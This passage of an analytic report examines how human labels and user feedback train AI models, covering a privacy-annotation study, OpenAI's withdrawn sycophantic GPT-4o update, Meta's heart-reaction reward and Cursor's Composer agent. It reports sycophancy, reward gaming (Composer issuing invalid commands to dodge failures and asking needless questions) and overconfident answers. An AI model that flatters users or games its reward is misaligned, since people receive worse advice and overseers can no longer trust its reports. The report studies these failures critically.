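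All three agents withheld more after training, and their omission rates reached 59% to 70% across the two prompts. Tamber and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to focus on leaks far more than on omissions. This is plausible because its targets didn't include the omission labels, but they didn't test this by training a version that included them. The preference labels may also have contributed, because annotators had been told to put privacy first. The length penalty was evidently not enough to prevent omissions, since a long message can still lack a fact the recipient needs.

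### Results with the annotations in the prompt

The annotation-conditioned reward gave the highest clean rate for every agent, under both prompts. The table compares it with the trained reward model and with a string-matching reward that uses no human labels:

| Agent and prompt | Before training | String matching | Trained reward model | Annotation-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
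| Qwen3-4B, privacy | 17.3% | 25.7% | 21.1% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, privacy | 16.6% | 25.7% | 21.8% | 31.8% |
| Nemotron, ordinary | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |
| Nemotron, privacy | 21.6% | 22.8% | 23.0% | 33.7% |

Many of these differences are small for a 200-task test, where the margin of error on the difference between two agents is about 9 points, assuming independent results. The consistency across agents is more convincing than any single row. Omissions also rose less than with the trained reward model. Under the ordinary prompt, they went up by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 7.6 for Qwen3-8B, and fell by 2.2 for Nemotron.

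The same untrained model was a harmful reward without the annotations and the best reward with them, which is good evidence that the annotations themselves carried useful information. It's less clear which part of them helped. The judge received omission marks and written reasons for the very task it was scoring, and the trained reward model never received either. Removing the written reasons, or only the omission marks, could separate these explanations.

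The string-matching reward comes from *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and Abdelnabi, 2025). Contextual integrity is the theory that privacy depends on whether sharing information suits the setting, so telling a doctor about an illness is fine but telling a client may not be. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), GPT-4 generated the training examples, each with a task, a list of information the agent needs to share, and a list of information it should withhold. The reward depends on whether the listed strings appear in the agent's message.

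Exact matching is easy to evade. If "oncology" is on the forbidden list, an email to the client that mentions a cancer appointment passes. Tamber and colleagues also found that 37 of the 729 examples were self-contradictory. In one hotel booking, for example, "250 attendees" was on both lists.

Even so, string matching did as well as the trained reward model, with each having the higher clean rate in three of the six rows. Human labels therefore didn't guarantee a better agent, and how the researchers used them mattered at least as much as having them. String matching also raised omissions by 5 to 13 points under the ordinary prompt, although it explicitly rewards sharing the necessary information. This is another reason to doubt that the missing omission labels fully explain why agents withheld too much.

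The comparison somewhat disadvantages string matching, because the agents trained with that reward used GPT-4's examples, while the other agents trained on tasks from the same source as the test. Training agents with each kind of reward on the same tasks would show how much of the advantage comes from human judgment.

### Larger models and other tests

Tamber and colleagues describe the trained Nemotron agent as within reach of proprietary frontier models. That is true of the weaker ones they tested. These are the results with the privacy prompt:

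| Agent | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.8% | 47.6% | 39.1% |
| Nemotron, annotation-conditioned | 17.8% | 55.5% | 33.7% |
| Nemotron, before training | 52.9% | 53.2% | 21.6% |

After training, Nemotron leaked less often than Claude Opus 4.7 and only slightly more often than GPT-5.5. The remaining gap is almost entirely in omissions, where the human labels were least reliable. A small model may also be worse at finding the relevant facts in a long record.

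A message can also protect private information but include an unsupported claim. In one test task, a manager asks the agent to tell the HR director why an employee is absent, giving only a high-level reason. The employee is in a police safehouse after testifying in court, and Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed this. The trained Nemotron agent gave only "a personal reason", but it also called the absence "non-disruptive", which the paper's summary of the case doesn't support. Annotators had boxes to mark leaks and omissions, but no box for invented statements.

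The researchers also tested the annotation-conditioned agents on two existing benchmarks. On PrivacyLens, which covers everyday tasks involving sensitive information, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3% and its helpfulness rose from 1.91 to 2.06 out of 3. On CIMemories, where an agent has a store of facts about its user, improper disclosures fell from 33.4% to 25.4%, and the share of relevant facts included rose from 32.6% to 35.6%. Both Qwen agents also improved on all four measures, but their PrivacyLens leak rates fell by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance.

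These results make it less likely that the agents had only learned the quirks of the *PrivacyAlign* tasks. They are weaker evidence that the agents learned human norms, because language models produced the labels in both benchmarks. In one PrivacyLens task, the agent has to email a fertility clinic the details the clinic needs, but the benchmark labels those details as sensitive. When Tamber and colleagues regenerated the CIMemories labels with GPT-5.5, the model marked an employee's attendance since becoming sober as necessary to mention in a performance review. Lan and colleagues also report transfer to PrivacyLens for agents trained on their synthetic data, so this transfer doesn't require human labels.

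All of these tests examine one agent acting for one user. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) includes the *PrivacyAlign* model in its tests of workplace systems that several people share. In these systems, private information can also reach the wrong colleague through shared memory or messages between agents, which the *PrivacyAlign* annotators never had to judge.

### How far to trust the evaluation

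The leak, omission and clean rates come from two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose prompts include the human annotations for each test task. Including the annotations increased agreement among four judges, raising the average pairwise kappa from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy, especially when they all read the same notes. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) had 94 people and five language models rate an assistant's responses to 90 PrivacyLens scenarios. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 versus 0.36), but the models' ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's average ratings (0.24 to 0.68).

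Tamber and colleagues therefore labelled 30 test tasks themselves, with two messages each, and treated these labels as gold. The closest match to the way the judges worked in the evaluation was a test in which a judge read the annotations on one message and then judged the other:

| Compared with the gold labels | Kappa, leaks | Kappa, omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
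| Judges with annotations on the other message | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Majority of the annotators | 0.62 | 0.39 |

With annotations, the judges came close to the annotators' majority verdict. But with only 60 messages, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so the improvement is uncertain. All four judges improved on leaks, but on omissions two improved and two got slightly worse.

The judges may also have been stricter than people about omissions. Annotators marked omissions in 16.5% of messages by large open models, while the judges marked them in 36.1% of messages by Gemini 3.1 Pro under the ordinary prompt. These rates aren't directly comparable because the messages differ. If the judges were equally strict with every agent, the clean rates would all be too low, but the ranking of agents could still be right.

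A more serious concern is that the evaluation resembles one of the rewards. The annotation-conditioned agents were trained on verdicts from a judge that read human annotations, then scored by judges that read the same kind of annotations. The judges were different models and the annotations for the test tasks were new to the agents, which limits the problem, but an agent could still have learned to get high scores from this type of judge in ways that people wouldn't value. Having new annotators directly compare messages from the differently trained agents would be a much stronger test.

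### What the study shows about quality and quantity

The study's best evidence about label quality is that detailed labels for the task at hand made a useless judge useful. Leaking, the problem people labelled reliably, also improved much more than the one they labelled unreliably. Neither result isolates the effect of label quality, because the researchers never trained on a noisier or cleaner version of the same labels.

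The study also didn't vary the number of annotations. Two or three people per task were enough for these gains, but we don't know whether one would have been enough, whether ten would have made the omission labels usable, or how the results would change with 300 tasks or 10,000. Finding out would take two separate experiments, one varying the number of annotators per task and one varying the number of tasks.

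More labels would probably affect the two rewards differently. The annotation-conditioned judge carries nothing over from one task to the next, so every new training task needs its own annotations, while a trained reward model can score tasks that nobody has annotated. The experiment apparently used the same tasks for both, so the trained model could not benefit from this ability.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (*CIDER*, 2026) did vary how many human judgments a model reads, though for a different purpose. They asked 169 people whether they would accept nine versions of a disclosure, from vague and anonymous to detailed and named, in each of up to ten situations. Language models then predicted each person's answers in a new situation from that person's earlier ones. Giving GPT-5.4 six earlier situations instead of one raised its accuracy by 7.1 points, to 72.5%, but only 1.4 points of this came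 from the last two situations. Qwen3-8B, which Tamber and colleagues used as both agent and judge, was 1.0 point less accurate with six situations than with four. If small judges have the same difficulty with group annotations, adding more annotators to each prompt may help little unless the judge is also more capable.

People's privacy standards differ, and adding annotators wouldn't necessarily make them converge. In Guo and colleagues' data, people rejected even the vaguest, anonymous version about 26% of the time and accepted the most detailed, named version 29% of the time. An agent trained on an average of such judgments will share too much for some users and too little for others, however precisely the developer measures the average.

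## Evidence from deployed systems

*PrivacyAlign* used 3,516 annotations from people who were paid to provide them. A company with a popular product can collect far more judgments for almost nothing, because people using the product for their own purposes click thumbs up or down on replies and accept or reject suggested edits. But users leave most replies unrated, and they usually rate a single reply without comparing it with an alternative.

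### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this made its answers less honest or useful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

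By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably contributed because users sometimes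 favour agreeable replies.

Changes that pass tests separately can still fail together. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.12 in favour of the flattering reply. Either change alone leaves the frank reply 0.08 ahead, but both together put the flattering reply 0.04 ahead.

OpenAI published its explanation a week after the release and called it an early assessment. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how many ratings it used or how much weight it gave them. The ratings' role before this update is unclear too, because the first account describes them as a regular part of training, while the second describes them as an additional signal introduced with it.

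### Why the tests missed the problem

Before launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and their behaviour is compared with that of other users. The A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also part of the reward, and a model trained to earn thumbs up will tend to pass a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

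OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some said this update "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and no launch test measured it, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers, released the update because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

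More ratings would not have helped, because the error is systematic and doesn't average out. With a million ratings, the margin of error on a 50% thumbs-up rate is just 0.1 percentage points, but the rate still measures only how often the users who leave ratings like a reply they have just read. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and then rates an encouraging reply can't yet know if it was good advice.

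OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and let some volunteers try models early. It would also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence for them is testers' impressions and A/B results look good. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback, but didn't explain how it would measure this. OpenAI doesn't say in either account that it stopped training on thumbs ratings.

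### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives many more figures for a similar signal, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can attach to a reply. About one message in a thousand receives one.

The researchers looked for a signal that correlated with long-term use. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs up went with 5% higher odds. These are only correlations. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it.

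Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of which had received a heart, to predict the chance that a reply would get one. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had directly optimized for hearts. The reward model's average scores for these versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that users gave.

Next, they used the model as a reward, alongside a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model that had both learned from expert annotators' comparisons. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

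| Weight on hearts | Replies that got a heart | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% (up 9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% (up 28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction describes a rise in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". But the chatbot with the 28% rise had a helpfulness score 16% lower than the baseline, and the safety score fell for both chatbots trained on hearts.

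Both chatbots also became more cheerful, and the hearts they received increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often give one at the end of a conversation. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts sometimes overused goodbyes, answering a string of gibberish messages with one after another.

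The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward model to counteract this. That model was trained on expert labels, which were fewer than the user labels but more careful.

A million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts, so the smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many. The interval for the larger gain, 19% to 37%, is well above zero.

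### Accepted and rejected code at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and trains two of its models on programmers' reactions. One of them, Tab, suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

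0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This method needs no separate reward model, because the programmer's choice provides the reward directly. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, though not every request leads to a suggestion that someone can accept or reject. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

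The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions per request as before, with fewer interruptions. Making fewer suggestions can raise the acceptance rate more easily than it can raise the amount of code people keep. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reports 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate for its own assistant, Copilot.

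*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In each round of training, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns the users' responses into rewards. It can release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

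Composer also found two ways to game its reward. One arose because Cursor initially discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Failing a hard task lowered the reward, but issuing an invalid command did not, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many. Without a correction, the agent would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

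Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get work done. This is convincing for faults that users notice, but a programmer may keep an edit that contains a hidden security flaw, and GPT-4o's trial users liked the sycophantic version. Models can also exploit automatic tests. Cursor reports that training a later model, Composer 2.5, on synthetic tasks with tests as the reward led to unexpected reward hacking.

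### Product trials and laboratory experiments

Of these cases, only Meta's published trial isolates the effect of the user signal, because its three chatbots differed only in the weight on hearts. Cursor reports the results of its A/B test of Composer but doesn't describe the comparison version in detail, and OpenAI has published no figures from its A/B tests. Companies also choose which cases to describe. OpenAI explained its reward signals after a public failure, and there is no similar account of updates where thumbs ratings did no harm, so these cases can't show how often training on user reactions goes wrong.

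Meta's results resemble the over-optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in simulations, where the true reward was known. But Meta's helpfulness score comes from another reward model, so the 16% drop is an imperfect measure of what users lost.

### What developers disclose about human labels in 2026

Developers now publish summaries of their training data under the EU's AI Act. The form covers sources such as websites, user data and synthetic data, but has no separate entry for preference labels, so a company can complete it without mentioning them.

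Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning, but doesn't say how much there was or whether people or AI models supplied the preferences. Anthropic may also train on chats that users report through thumbs-up, thumbs-down and feedback buttons. The summary doesn't specify whether the rating itself affects the reward.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it uses the later stages of training to try to align the model with the values in Claude's constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. In the sections on training and crowd workers, Anthropic doesn't report how much of the feedback comes from people.

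The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a review in which Anthropic used AI tools to summarize about 1.5 million training episodes. Claude models then read roughly 400 full transcripts, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. The review found that the model sometimes stated answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported. People who tried the model before its release had similar complaints, so a small amount of written feedback revealed the same problem as a very large automated review.

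OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists conversations from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, synthetic data from earlier models, and examples of office work that experienced professionals created. It doesn't mention preference labels or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI wrote in the system card for the earlier GPT-5.6 that the training data included information from users and "human trainers and researchers". The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't include this wording. The omission isn't evidence that the practice changed, because the training summary, dated one day earlier, still lists data from users and professionals. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better alignment to the grading in reinforcement learning, but doesn't say in its description of the training whether people, rubrics or AI models do the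 grading.

The Astra card is clearer about human feedback in testing. OpenAI reuses conversations in which users flagged a factual error and checks whether the new model repeats it. Such a flag is more informative than a thumbs down because it identifies a specific claim that someone can verify. The card also warns that longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because they have more chances to meet the rubrics' criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts points for long answers, which lowers Astra's score on the professional version from 68.2 to 64.7.

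The documents for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra don't include enough information to work out how much of either model's reward comes from human judgments. Some developers that release their models' weights have been more specific. Han and colleagues state which labels trained each of Meta's three reward models and how heavily each one counted, and DeepSeek has described the rewards for its V4 models, as noted earlier.
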